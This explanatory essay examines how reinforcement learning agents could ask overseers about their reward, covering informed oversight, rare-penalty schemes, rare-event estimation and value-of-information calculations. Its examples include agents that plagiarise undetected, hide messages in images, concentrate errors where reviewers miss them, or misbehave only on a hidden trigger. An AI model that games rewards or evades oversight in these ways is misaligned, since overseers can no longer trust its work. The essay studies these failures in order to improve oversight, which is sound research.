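# Value-of-information reasoning for reinforcement learning agents that ask about their reward

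## Penalties that almost never occur, and the proposal to ask instead

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, so that actions that brought high reward become more frequent. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but most work that people want done has no such rules, so an overseer, either a person or another computer system, has to judge what the agent did. Because an overseer's time is expensive, developers often train a second system, the reward model, to predict the overseer's scores, and the agent learns from those predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained partly in this way.

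An agent trained in this way learns only from the rewards it receives. If a harmful action draws a penalty once in a million attempts, the agent will see no penalty for it in nearly every training run. Value-of-information reasoning is a proposed solution. An agent that keeps an explicit estimate of its reward, and of how uncertain that estimate is, could ask the overseer questions after working out how valuable each answer would be. It might then learn that the action is bad without performing it. William Saunders suggested a version of this while defending a scheme of rare, very large penalties, and the problem with that scheme explains why an agent would need to ask.

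### Judging an action without knowing how it came about

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described what he called the informed oversight problem. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, presents it as an interaction between an agent and an overseer. The agent receives an input and produces an action. The overseer looks at the action and returns a reward, and training searches for a policy that earns a high reward. The overseer has a view of what makes an action good, written U, and wants the trained policy to maximise U to the best of the agent's ability. But the reward can depend only on what the overseer can see.

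Christiano's example is plagiarism. The agent has to write an original critical analysis, with a library as its source material. The overseer does not want it to copy from the books, but the library is so large that the overseer can consult only a small part of it when working out the reward. An analysis copied from an obscure book reads like good original work and earns a good score. The overseer would recognise the copying at once if shown the book.

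A more intelligent overseer does not remove the problem. For rewards to work as intended, jessicat (2016) writes in *Informed oversight*, a LessWrong wiki entry, the reward must be an efficient estimate of the action's true worth from the agent's point of view, which means roughly that the agent cannot foresee the direction of the overseer's mistakes. An agent that has copied a book can foresee the mistake. The entry's other examples have the same structure. In one, an agent solves a Sudoku and hands in part of the solution, and the overseer, who can find solutions of its own, still cannot tell whether this part belongs to one. In another, the agent draws pictures of cats, some with messages hidden in the pixels. An overseer who cannot detect the messages has to give all the pictures the same score, so it either rewards the hidden messages or fails to reward their absence.

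One remedy is to let the overseer inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its output. As jessicat notes, this requires the overseer to understand something about the agent's internal workings. Another remedy is to reward the agent for explaining itself, by adding a measure of how informative the explanation was to the overseer's evaluation of the action. Saunders notes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation of the action. For example, an agent that admits which source it plagiarized gets a lower evaluation for its essay, so the reward for the explanation has to outweigh that loss.

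The problem remains open, and it now applies to work that laboratories would like to hand over to AI, as well as to imagined libraries. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that carry out alignment research for human reviewers to check. It argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. As in the plagiarism case, errors go undetected, but this can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, because training favours work that scores well, including work with undetected errors.

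### Improbable Oversight

Saunders accepts that the overseer will usually miss the copying and tries to compensate with a heavier penalty when it is detected. The principle comes from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. If the overseer can detect a forbidden action with any probability above zero, it can set a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

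The overseer begins by drawing a piece of advice, r, at random from a large set. In the library case r is a handful of books. It then examines the agent's action a with r to hand. Write F(a, r) = 1 if the action now looks forbidden, and F(a, r) = 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability that a random draw exposes the action, and let B(a) be the ordinary reward, the one the overseer would give without any advice. In a simplified version of the scheme the agent receives

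- B(a), if F(a, r) = 0;
- B(a) − k/p, if F(a, r) = 1,

where k is a fixed number larger than any ordinary reward. The penalty has size k/p and arrives with probability p, so on average it costs the agent exactly k, and the expected reward for a forbidden action is B(a) − k. Suppose ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1 and k is 2. Even a brilliant piece of plagiarism then has an expected reward of −1, while an honest essay keeps whatever it earned. The size of p has dropped out. An overseer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the source deters the agent as strongly, on paper, as an overseer who always finds it.

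The probabilities can get very small. If the overseer pulls five books from a library of a million and the agent copied a single book, the chance of pulling that book is 1 in 200,000, and the penalty with k = 2 is 400,000. If the agent spliced two books together, and the copying is detectable only when the overseer pulls both, the chance is about 1 in 50 billion and the penalty is about 100 billion.

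Saunders also considers two sources of advice other than books. One is to draw locations in a record of the agent's memory, in the hope that a forbidden action leaves a trace somewhere. The other is to draw from all strings of text below some length, a few of which would happen to describe how the agent is deceiving the overseer. Most of those strings would be garbage that the overseer could ignore, but a long enough list could include one that persuades the overseer that every safe action is forbidden.

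The scheme depends on two assumptions that Saunders states at the outset. The set of advice must always contain at least one piece that would expose the concealment and, more importantly, the agent must correctly model how the modified reward comes about.

A further difficulty is that the overseer does not normally know p. It could divide instead by the probability of drawing the particular piece of advice that exposed the action. Each exposing piece then adds k to the expected penalty, so an action that ten different draws would expose has an expected penalty of ten times k. This matters for an agent that is unsure whether it has done anything wrong. Saunders imagines an agent that must choose between analysing Shakespeare and an obscure blog post, and that fears resembling some book it has never read. Because so many books discuss Shakespeare, an essay on him is much more likely to resemble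 several of them by accident, and the agent picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be worth more. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions whose violations, if any, would be hard to detect.

Saunders wants the agent to minimise w, the probability that its action is forbidden. If the overseer knew p, the expected reward would be B(a) − kw, and k would set how heavily the risk of wrongdoing counts against the quality of the work. He grants that knowing p is unrealistic and suggests using a lower bound instead. An estimate of p that is too low makes the penalty too large, which preserves the deterrent but makes the agent somewhat too cautious. An estimate that is too high is dangerous. If the overseer believes p is ten times higher than it is, the average penalty for plagiarism falls from 2 to 0.2, and the agent again has reason to plagiarise an essay worth 0.9.

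### Why the penalty does not teach

All of this concerns the expected reward, the average over every draw the overseer might make. A learning agent receives only one draw at a time and has to estimate that average from experience.

The penalty equals k/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its variance, which measures spread around the mean, is (k/p)² × p(1 − p) = k²(1 − p)/p, or about k²/p for small p. Dividing by p therefore restores the expected penalty to k but increases the variance. In the discussion that followed the proposal, a commenter pointed out that the agent needs about Var/ε² training examples to estimate an action's expected reward to within an error of ε, where Var is the variance of the reward. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the requirement grows as p shrinks, as follows.

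| Chance of detection, p | Size of the penalty, k/p | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | about 400,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 million | about 400 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 billion | about 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) |

At one plagiarised essay a second, the trials in the last row would take more than 12,000 years. A looser error of 0.5 might be enough to learn only that copying scores below zero, but that would still take 16 billion trials.

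The variance formula understates the problem, because it suggests an estimate that fluctuates around the right answer. Take a training run with a million plagiarised essays and a detection chance of one in a billion. In 999 out of 1,000 such runs, no penalty ever arrives, and the agent's experience is identical to that of an agent whose overseer has no penalties at all. In the remaining run, the agent receives a penalty of two billion, and its average reward for copying comes out near −2,000 when the true figure is about −1. The estimates average out to the true figure across all possible runs, but no single run produces it. Even the agent that receives the penalty learns little that is useful. If the developers rescale rewards so that the largest penalty fits the range their algorithm can handle, the difference between an excellent essay and a worthless one shrinks to half a billionth.

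Researchers who try to measure rare failures in AI systems face the same problem. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former employee of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a tester with enough computing power for 10,000 runs. If none of them ends in catastrophe, the tester cannot know whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Similarly, a learning agent that has never incurred a penalty cannot tell from its own experience how rare that penalty is.

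### Making the rare event common

If the overseer could arrange to draw the incriminating book half the time, as in the first row of the table, the penalty would shrink to 4 and 400 trials would be enough. This is an example of importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution q in which the rare event is frequent, then multiplying each result by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under q. The expected value stays the same, and a well-chosen q greatly reduces the variance.

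The technique works in reinforcement learning when the designer knows where the rare events are. *FIRE* (2022) applies it to edge computing, where a network operator moves services between servers close to the users and must allow for occasional server failures. Its algorithm samples failures more often than they occur and corrects each learning step by a weight. If ε(s) is the true probability that a failure follows state s, and ε̂(s) is the inflated one, a step without a failure has the weight (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)). The operator knows what a server failure is and can simulate one at will. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) addresses the harder case of a large or continuous set of states in which the dangerous region is visited too seldom for a reliable estimate. Its method learns to change the probabilities of moving between states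 so that the rare event is generated efficiently.

Without that knowledge, somebody has to search for the rare event, and the search can fail. Wu and Hilton tested this search on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. For each model they picked output words with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running more than four billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Their two importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output, to search for inputs that trigger the word. Both beat plain sampling, and they tended to beat extrapolating from the model's ordinary behaviour. But both methods depend on finding such inputs, and when these are hard to find the estimate will probably be zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language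 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest targets.

That paper's own method breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones, each defined by a higher score than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. The method needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, and the library probably doesn't offer one, because ruling out one book as the essay's source reveals little about which book is.

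A more radical idea is to stop sampling and calculate the network's average output from its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for a simple type of neural network, and suggests that further work could make training much more efficient where rare events dominate the loss. So far the result covers wide networks before any training, and the method performs poorly on narrow ones. *Low Probability Estimation* is pessimistic about the whole programme. One of its examples, which it credits to Christiano, is an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. Any set of test inputs that people construct beforehand is astronomically unlikely to include those factors.

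The commenter on Saunders's proposal had made a similar point about plagiarism, saying it was unclear how anyone would construct a distribution that gives the right list of books a reasonable probability. The overseer does not know which book the agent used, though the agent often does.

### The proposal to ask

Saunders's first defence in that discussion was that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not need to experience the penalty. If it understood how the modified reward comes about, it could calculate the expected value itself and conclude that plagiarism is not worthwhile. He wrote that he was convinced of this but could not state it rigorously. In the same comment, he also suggested showing the agent prepared examples of plagiarism with the appropriate negative rewards attached.

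The commenter replied that the expected-value argument assumes someone can specify the agent's goals. A reinforcement learning agent gets whatever functions as its goals from training, so very large punishments have to occur at some point in training. The commenter also doubted that prepared examples would be enough, because the agent could not tell from them whether all plagiarism is punished or only plagiarism by the methods shown, and the most important cases are those nobody anticipated, such as a new way of hiding messages. The commenter conceded, however, that the scheme might work if the agent had access to low-variance estimates of its expected reward.

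Saunders responded by proposing an agent that can ask for such estimates. He offered this as a sketch to try out in a toy model.

1. The agent keeps an internal estimate of the ordinary reward B(a) and another of F(a, r), the verdict on an action in the light of a piece of advice. Each estimate comes with a good model of its own uncertainty.
2. From these the agent predicts the modified reward, penalty included, and chooses actions to maximise the prediction. It could do so by simulation: draw a great many pieces of advice, look up the estimated verdict on each, apply the penalty where it falls due, and take the average.
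3. Before acting, or as an action in its own right, the agent may ask for the value of F(a, r) for a specific pair of action and advice. It may also ask for an overall verdict on the action, F(a), as long as it allows for the chance that this verdict is wrong.
4. The agent decides whether to ask by the value of information, the rise in expected reward from choosing after an answer instead of before it.
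5. The answer updates the estimates, and the agent acts on the new ones.

If every step works, the agent learns that plagiarism is a bad choice even though the overseer never catches it.

The simulation in the second step could have the same problem as the training, since a billion-to-one event is as rare among simulated draws as among real ones. Simulated draws take much less effort, though, and an agent that knows the penalty rule can skip most of them. Because the penalty is k/p and arrives with probability p, the average reward is B(a) − kw, where w is the agent's probability that the action is forbidden. The agent therefore only has to determine whether there is a book that would expose this essay, rather than estimate a tiny probability.

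Suppose the copied essay earns 0.9 from an overseer who suspects nothing, an honest one earns 0.6, and k is 2. If w is the probability the agent assigns to the overseer objecting to copying, then copying has the higher expected reward when 0.9 − 2w > 0.6, or w < 0.15. An agent with w = 0.1 will therefore copy. If it first asks whether the overseer objects to the essay, presented together with the book it came from, a "yes" reverses the decision without the 400 billion trials it would otherwise need.

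How far this meets the commenter's objection depends on what part of the agent comes from training. Suppose the developers train one large network on nothing but the rewards it receives, and hope that it comes to reason about expected penalties. Then the objection stands. A network that takes the unseen penalty into account and a network that ignores it will receive the same rewards in nearly every run, so nothing in training favours the first, and nothing gives it a reason to ask. Saunders's sketch divides the labour differently. The designers write in the penalty rule and the decision to maximise the predicted reward, and training only has to supply the estimates of B and F. Those can improve with every answer, and answers arrive whenever the agent asks. In such an agent the large punishment does not have to occur, because the designers have already told the agent how large it is. The price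 is a restriction on the kind of agent that will do. It must have separate, legible estimates of its reward and must actually use them to choose. (Other researchers have trained policies to ask questions through ordinary reward, which is a different route.)

### Which questions reveal anything

The exchange did not go into which pairs (a, r) the agent should ask about, and the proposal's success depends on it.

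Suppose the agent picks r at random, which makes its questions equivalent to the overseer's original spot checks. If the essay is plagiarised, the question exposes it with probability p, so with p at one in a billion the answer will almost certainly be "no". The agent should learn next to nothing from that, because it expected a "no" in either case. Starting from w = 0.1, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence) lowers w by less than one ten-billionth. It would take about 700 million such answers to halve the odds that the essay is forbidden. An agent that calculates correctly will therefore place almost no value on the question and decline to ask it.

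Suppose the agent copied the essay from a book it can identify. It asks about the essay and that book, and the overseer compares the two, so the overseer no longer has to find the source by luck. Informed oversight was hard because the agent had information that the overseer lacked, but here the agent uses that information to choose what to ask.

In an example from jessicat, the agent knows something that the overseer could almost never guess but can easily check. A one-way function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a string of bits within microseconds, and nobody has a practical way to reverse it. Suppose the overseer wants strings that were not made by applying the function to the digits 111 followed by some further string x. The overseer cannot tell from the output alone whether a string was made this way. If x is 100 bits long, a random guess at it succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts.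 But an agent that made the string this way knows x and can include it in its question, and the overseer can then confirm the match by running the function once.

The agent has to include the evidence of plagiarism in its question. If it asks only whether its essay is acceptable, which is the overall verdict F(a) in the third step above, it gets the opinion of an overseer who has not seen the book, and that opinion caused the original problem. Saunders's condition that the agent should allow for error in such answers is therefore essential, because an agent that treated them as correct would become more confident that its plagiarism was acceptable.

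The agent cannot always name a revealing r. Its essay may resemble a book it has never read, as in the Shakespeare case, and then it is no better placed than the overseer. It may also have absorbed a text during training and reproduce passages without a record of their source. This seems the more serious limitation for language models, because their knowledge is stored in their weights and not in a list of consulted books. Finally, the agent may never consider that copying could be an offence. If w is exactly zero, no answer can change it, so asking has no value. The estimate of F must therefore allow for verdicts the agent has never met, and whether present methods of representing uncertainty do that is a separate question.

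The commenter's worry about prepared examples also applies to answers. An overseer who condemns copying from one book has not ruled on close paraphrase or on translation from a foreign edition, so the agent still has to generalise from the verdicts it has. Its advantage over an agent trained on a fixed set of examples is that when it thinks of a new method, it can ask about it before deciding whether to use it. It has this advantage only if it notices that the method is new.

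### The overseer and the reward model

Step three doesn't specify whom the agent asks. A human overseer is slow and expensive, so it is tempting to have the agent query a reward model, which returns a result in a fraction of a second.

When the overseer compares an essay with a book for the first time, the verdict is new evidence about what the overseer approves of. A reward model's answer is based only on the overseer's past verdicts that it was trained on. It may still help an agent that never saw those verdicts or could not have drawn the right lesson from them. But an agent that treats each of the model's answers as new evidence will grow more certain with every question without learning anything more about the overseer.

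The agent also inherits the model's errors, which are easy to predict in the plagiarism case. A model of the ordinary reward, trained on the scores of an overseer who missed the copying, will learn that copied essays are good. A model of F trained on random pairs of essays and books does no better. If one pair in a billion is incriminating, a model that always answers "not forbidden" is wrong once in a billion cases, and ordinary training will do little to improve it. The agent could then ask exactly the right question about the right book and still get a confident "not forbidden", because the rare event missing from its own experience would also be missing from the model's training data.

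Overseers also make mistakes. Saunders has to assume that an overseer who sees the plagiarised essay and its source will recognise the copying, which is a modest assumption when the source is a book and a much stronger one when it is a page of computer memory. But the overseer does compare the two directly, whereas the model's answer depends on whether anyone has made a similar comparison before and on how far the model generalises from it. A value-of-information calculation should therefore treat the overseer and the model as separate sources, each with its own query cost c and chance of error. The model's query cost is low enough for the agent to use it freely where the overseer has already judged many similar cases, but the agent should ask the overseer about an essay paired with a book that no one has yet compared with anything.

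## What an answer is worth

The agent has to estimate the value of an answer before receiving it to decide whether to ask the overseer, the reward model, or neither. Decision theorists developed a method for this in the 1950s and 1960s, for people who could pay for a survey or an experiment before making a choice. The method compares the reward the agent expects if it chooses now with the reward it expects if it chooses after receiving the answer.

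In a small example, an agent can act or abstain. Acting earns +1 if the action is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and abstaining earns 0. The agent estimates a 1% chance of harm, so acting is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 on average, and an agent that cannot ask will act. It would abstain only if it put the chance of harm above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, where the expected gain and loss cancel out.

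### Perfect and imperfect answers

If an overseer always knows whether the action is harmful, the agent expects to hear "harmless" 99% of the time, in which case it acts and earns 1, and "harmful" 1% of the time, in which case it abstains and earns 0. Before hearing the answer, it therefore expects to earn 0.99, which is 0.20 more than it expects from acting at once. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). All of it comes from the answer "harmful", which avoids a loss of 20 but has only a 1% chance, for an average gain of 0.20, since the agent would have acted anyway if the answer were "harmless".

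In general, let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know, and R(a, θ) for the reward of action a if θ is the truth. Then

EVPI = E[max over a of R(a, θ)] − max over a of E[R(a, θ)],

where E is the average under the agent's present probabilities. In the first term the agent learns θ and then chooses. In the second it chooses first.

Real overseers make mistakes. If y is an answer that may be wrong or partial, the agent can only revise its probabilities after hearing it and take the action that looks best under the revised ones, its posterior. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

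EVSI = E_y[max over a of E[R(a, θ) | y]] − max over a of E[R(a, θ)],

where E_y averages over the answers the agent might hear, and the bar means "given". If the overseer in the example is right 90% of the time, whatever the truth, the calculation runs as follows.

| Answer | Probability of hearing it | Chance of harm afterwards | Worth of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.108 | 8.3% | −0.75 | Abstain |
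| "Harmless" | 0.892 | 0.11% | 0.976 | Act |

The agent expects 0.892 × 0.976 = 0.871 if it asks, so the answer is worth 0.871 − 0.79 = 0.081. Harm is so rare that 11 out of 12 "harmful" verdicts are false alarms, but the agent should still obey them because a missed harm loses twenty times as much reward as a missed opportunity. For an overseer who is right with probability q, the EVSI is max(0, 1.19q − 0.99). It reaches its maximum of 0.20 when the overseer is perfect and is zero when the overseer's accuracy is below about 83%.

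The terms EVPI and EVSI come from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which also defines the expected net gain of sampling as the EVSI minus the expected cost of the information. For a single question with query cost c, the net gain is EVSI − c, so an optimal agent asks when the EVSI exceeds c. At c = 0.05 the agent in the example should ask the 90% overseer, and at c = 0.10 it should act without asking. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to an agent that sees its reward only if it incurs the query cost.

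The subtraction makes sense only if the cost and the reward are in the same units and combine by addition. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* gives the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director may measure both the benefit of the decision and the cost of a further trial in patients cured, counting the trial's cost as its effect on the number cured among its participants. An overseer's time is harder to convert, because somebody has to decide how much reward an hour of it is worth, and every later decision about whether to ask depends on that figure.

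EVPI is easier to calculate than EVSI, because it does not require a model of how the overseer errs, and it is an upper limit on EVSI. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to remove an uncertainty for a fee. No survey or experiment can be worth more than the clairvoyant's information, so a company should turn down any that costs more than that information is worth. The same limit applies to a series of questions. If each question reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 and the EVPI is 0.20, a plan that commits the agent to more than 20 questions will lose more reward than the answers can be expected to add.

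### Why a free answer cannot lower expected reward

In the example, every answer was worth either something or nothing. This holds generally, and the proof is short.

1. Let a* be the action the agent would take without asking. When the answer y arrives, a* is still available, so the best action given y is worth at least as much as a* given y.
2. This is true of every possible answer, so it remains true on average. The average worth of the best action after the answer is at least the average worth of a* after the answer.
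3. The average worth of a* after the answer equals its worth now. In the table, 0.108 × (−0.75) + 0.892 × 0.976 = 0.79, which is what acting was worth at the start. The agent cannot expect its opinion of an action to move in a particular direction, or it would already have moved it.
4. The expected reward after a free answer is therefore at least the expected reward without it.

The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. The two are equal, and the answer has no value, only when a* remains a best action whatever the answer is. The same argument shows that EVSI never exceeds EVPI, since an agent that knows θ could ignore y.

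Philosophers usually cite a 1967 article by I. J. Good for the result that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. Good proved it within the decision theory that Leonard Savage had set out in 1954, and *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits Savage with a proof as well. Ramsey had already proved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson that later writers had neglected.

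Good's proof covers agents that learn something for certain. This includes agents that receive fallible answers, because the agent knows what the overseer replied even if it does not know whether the reply is right. If a message is so garbled that the agent is unsure what it heard, the proof no longer applies. Graves extends the theorem to agents that use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule to update their beliefs on such uncertain evidence.

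The proof holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim plainly false. Step 1 requires that a* still be available after the question and yield the same reward as it would have before. If the opportunity lapses while the overseer thinks, or if the overseer reacts to being asked by changing the reward, even a free question can leave the agent worse off. Step 3 requires that the agent update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and have no influence over the answer (agents with such influence are a separate problem).

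The theorem's averages use the agent's own probabilities, so the proof shows that asking looks worthwhile to the agent. Asking is guaranteed to be worthwhile on average only if those probabilities are correct. For example, an agent might believe the overseer is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%. It asks, expecting to gain 0.081, and abstains whenever it hears "harmful". Its true expected reward is 1.19 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.752, which is less than the 0.79 it would have earned by acting without asking. Asking therefore lowers its expected reward by 0.038 even though the answer is free, and the agent's calculation would not reveal the loss.

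### When the agent acts over many steps

Most agents make a sequence of choices, and each choice affects which ones come next. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards. Each step's reward usually counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

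Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, treat an agent that knows everything about such a process except the reward. The agent has a list of possible reward functions R₁ to Rₙ and a probability for each, which together make up its state of knowledge ψ. If no more information will ever arrive, it can forget the list and plan on the mean reward, which for action a in state s is

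R̄(s, a) = ψ(1)R₁(s, a) + … + ψ(n)Rₙ(s, a).

This works because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The probability of reaching each state does not depend on which reward function is right, so only the rewards need averaging. A policy's average value over the whole list therefore equals its value under the mean reward. As Cohn and colleagues note, finding the best policy is then no harder than in an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the agent can compute the mean efficiently.

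But the mean leaves out the information that makes a question valuable. The action in the example has the same mean reward as one that certainly earns 0.79, so an agent that will receive no more information should be indifferent between them. Yet a perfect answer about the first action is worth 0.20, while an answer about the second is worth nothing. An agent that stores only a mean reward, as an agent trained against an ordinary reward model does, cannot tell the two actions apart, so it has no basis for deciding what to ask.

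To value a question q, the agent has to return to its full list. Each possible reply would turn ψ into some new state of knowledge ψ′. Write V*(s, ψ) for the highest expected sum of rewards the agent can get from state s if it plans on the mean reward under ψ. Then

EVSI(q) = Σ P(ψ′ | ψ, q) V*(s, ψ′) − V*(s, ψ),

with the sum running over the possible replies. For EVPI, each reply reveals the true reward function, and the first term becomes the average of the best values under R₁ to Rₙ. The proof carries over with whole policies in place of single actions, so both quantities are still at least zero.

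One answer can be worth much more when it informs a sequence of choices. If the agent faces the same act-or-abstain choice 1,000 times without discounting, and the action is either harmful every time or harmless every time, a single 90% accurate answer is worth 1,000 × 0.081 = 81. The question still costs c only once, so at c = 1 it is well worth asking before the whole series but not before a single choice. Discounting reduces the answer's value. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of choices counts as 100 undiscounted ones, and the answer is worth 8.1. The multiplication also depends on the action's harmfulness staying the same across choices. If each occasion instead carries its own independent 1% risk, an answer about one occasion gives no information about the others, and the agent has to ask again each time.

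The figure of 81 also assumes that the agent learns nothing from acting, as when an overseer almost never catches a plagiarised essay. If the agent saw the −20 as soon as it caused harm, it could act once and stop if the penalty arrived. Its expected total would be 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 20 = 989.8, against 990 with perfect information, so the EVPI would fall from 200 to 0.2. The 90% accurate answer would be worth nothing, since even after hearing "harmful" the agent would do better to try the action and see. Questions are worth most when they concern harms that experience does not reveal. When the penalty is visible, the agent can expect more reward from trying the action, even though this may cause the harm, as long as the penalty is smaller than the prospect of 1,000 future gains. If the designers think that a single instance of the harm is unacceptable, they have to set the penalty to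 reflect this.

### Answers worth nothing

If the chance of harm p is below 1 in 21, the agent will act unless an answer tells it not to. A perfect answer avoids a loss of 20 when acting would be harmful, so the EVPI of a single choice is 20p. At p = 0 the EVPI is zero, so an agent that assigns no probability to harm never asks, however small the penalty for asking.

A probability that is merely much too low has nearly the same effect. If the agent puts the chance of harm at one in a million, it values a perfect answer at 0.00002, and a query cost of 0.001 is enough to stop it asking. If the true chance is 1%, the answer was worth 0.20, so the agent has underestimated its value by a factor of 10,000. It will keep doing so because it never gets the answer that would correct it. The calculation takes the probabilities as given, so whether the agent asks when it should depends on where they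 come from.

An answer can also be worthless because it cannot change what the agent does, even if the agent learns something from it. For example, when the 70% accurate overseer says "harmful", the agent raises its estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to 2.3%. This is still below the 4.8% at which it would abstain, so it acts whichever answer it hears.

In longer tasks, some rewards are irrelevant because no policy avoids them. Krueger and colleagues point out that every game of chess starts from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning the reward for that position. A theorem of Cohn and colleagues covers less extreme cases. If two mean reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, then the best values the agent can achieve under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). An answer that changes the mean reward by at most ε can therefore add at most 2ε/(1 − γ)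 to the value the agent achieves, because its existing policy remains nearly optimal. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02.

The value of an answer is therefore different from the amount of information in it. Howard makes this point against attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so losing all one's savings and eating an unusual dinner carry equal information if they are equally likely. In the running example, suppose the agent initially puts the chance that the action is harmful at 50%. A 90% accurate answer then removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. But even after the answer "harmless", a 10% chance of harm remains, so the agent abstains whichever answer it gets, and the answer is worth nothing. If the initial chance of harm is 1%, an equally accurate answer removes only about 0.025 bits but is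 worth 0.081.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company is uncertain about its cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and about the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The range of uncertainty is only twice as large for the rival bid, but the information is 27 times as valuable because the company can use it to win the contract at the highest possible price.

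### One question at a time

Howard then calculates that learning both numbers would be worth 29/96, while their separate values add up to 28/96. Knowing its own cost keeps the company from winning a contract at a loss, and knowing the rival bid lets it win at the highest possible price. Only a company that knows both can take every profitable contract at that price and decline the rest.

This is a difficulty for any agent that values questions myopically, that is, one at a time, as if no further question could follow. A single answer from the 70% accurate overseer is worth nothing. But if two such overseers answer independently and both reply "harmful", the chance of harm rises to 5.2%, just above the threshold, and the agent abstains. This happens 9.4% of the time, and asking both is worth 0.0089. A myopic agent would value the first question at zero and act without considering the second.

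The agent should abstain whenever "harmful" answers outnumber "harmless" ones by two or more, so the value of a batch of answers grows unevenly.

| Independent 70% accurate answers | Value of the batch | Added by the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 0.0419 | 0.0330 |
| 4 | 0.0475 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.0752 | 0.0277 |

The fifth answer adds about five times as much as the fourth, so an agent that looked ahead and stopped as soon as another answer added less than the one before would stop at the wrong point. This problem is common in repeated choices. Krueger and colleagues observe that one more data point usually doesn't change which action the agent thinks is best, so a greedy agent gives information too little value, or none, and stops asking too early.

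Myopia can also make a set of questions look too valuable. Two independent answers from the 90% accurate overseer are together worth 0.152, a little less than twice 0.081. If the second answer always repeats the first, the pair is worth only 0.081. This is likely when the agent asks a reward model the same question twice, or asks two models trained on the same verdicts. The table applies only to answers whose errors are independent.

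### Planning over beliefs

The exact solution treats asking as one more action. An ordinary action changes the state of the world. A question leaves the world alone and changes what the agent believes. If the agent plans over pairs (s, ψ), made up of a state of the world and a state of knowledge, both kinds of action fit into a single equation. When answers arrive at once and acting reveals no reward, the value of a pair is the larger of two quantities:

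- for the best ordinary action a, R̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, ψ);
- for the best question q, −c + Σ P(ψ′ | ψ, q) V(s, ψ′).

The V inside the second line already allows for further questions, so the agent values each one as part of a plan.

Suppose that, with the 70% accurate overseers, each question reduces the agent's reward by 0.005 and the agent can ask at most two. The agent works backwards from the second question.

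1. If the first answer is "harmless", the chance of harm falls to 0.4%. A second answer could not change the decision, so the agent acts.
2. If the first answer is "harmful", the chance of harm is 2.3%, and a second answer is worth 0.0293. After the cost, asking gains 0.0243.
3. The first answer will be "harmful" 30.4% of the time. The opportunity to ask again is therefore worth 0.304 × 0.0243 = 0.0074 at the start, which exceeds the 0.005 the first question costs. The agent asks, with an expected net gain of about 0.0024.

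A myopic agent would not ask the first question, because that question alone loses 0.005. An agent that had to commit to both questions in advance would not ask either, because asking them subtracts 0.010 and the answers are worth 0.0089. Only the conditional plan, in which the agent skips the second question if the first answer makes it pointless, has a positive net value. It uses 1.3 questions on average.

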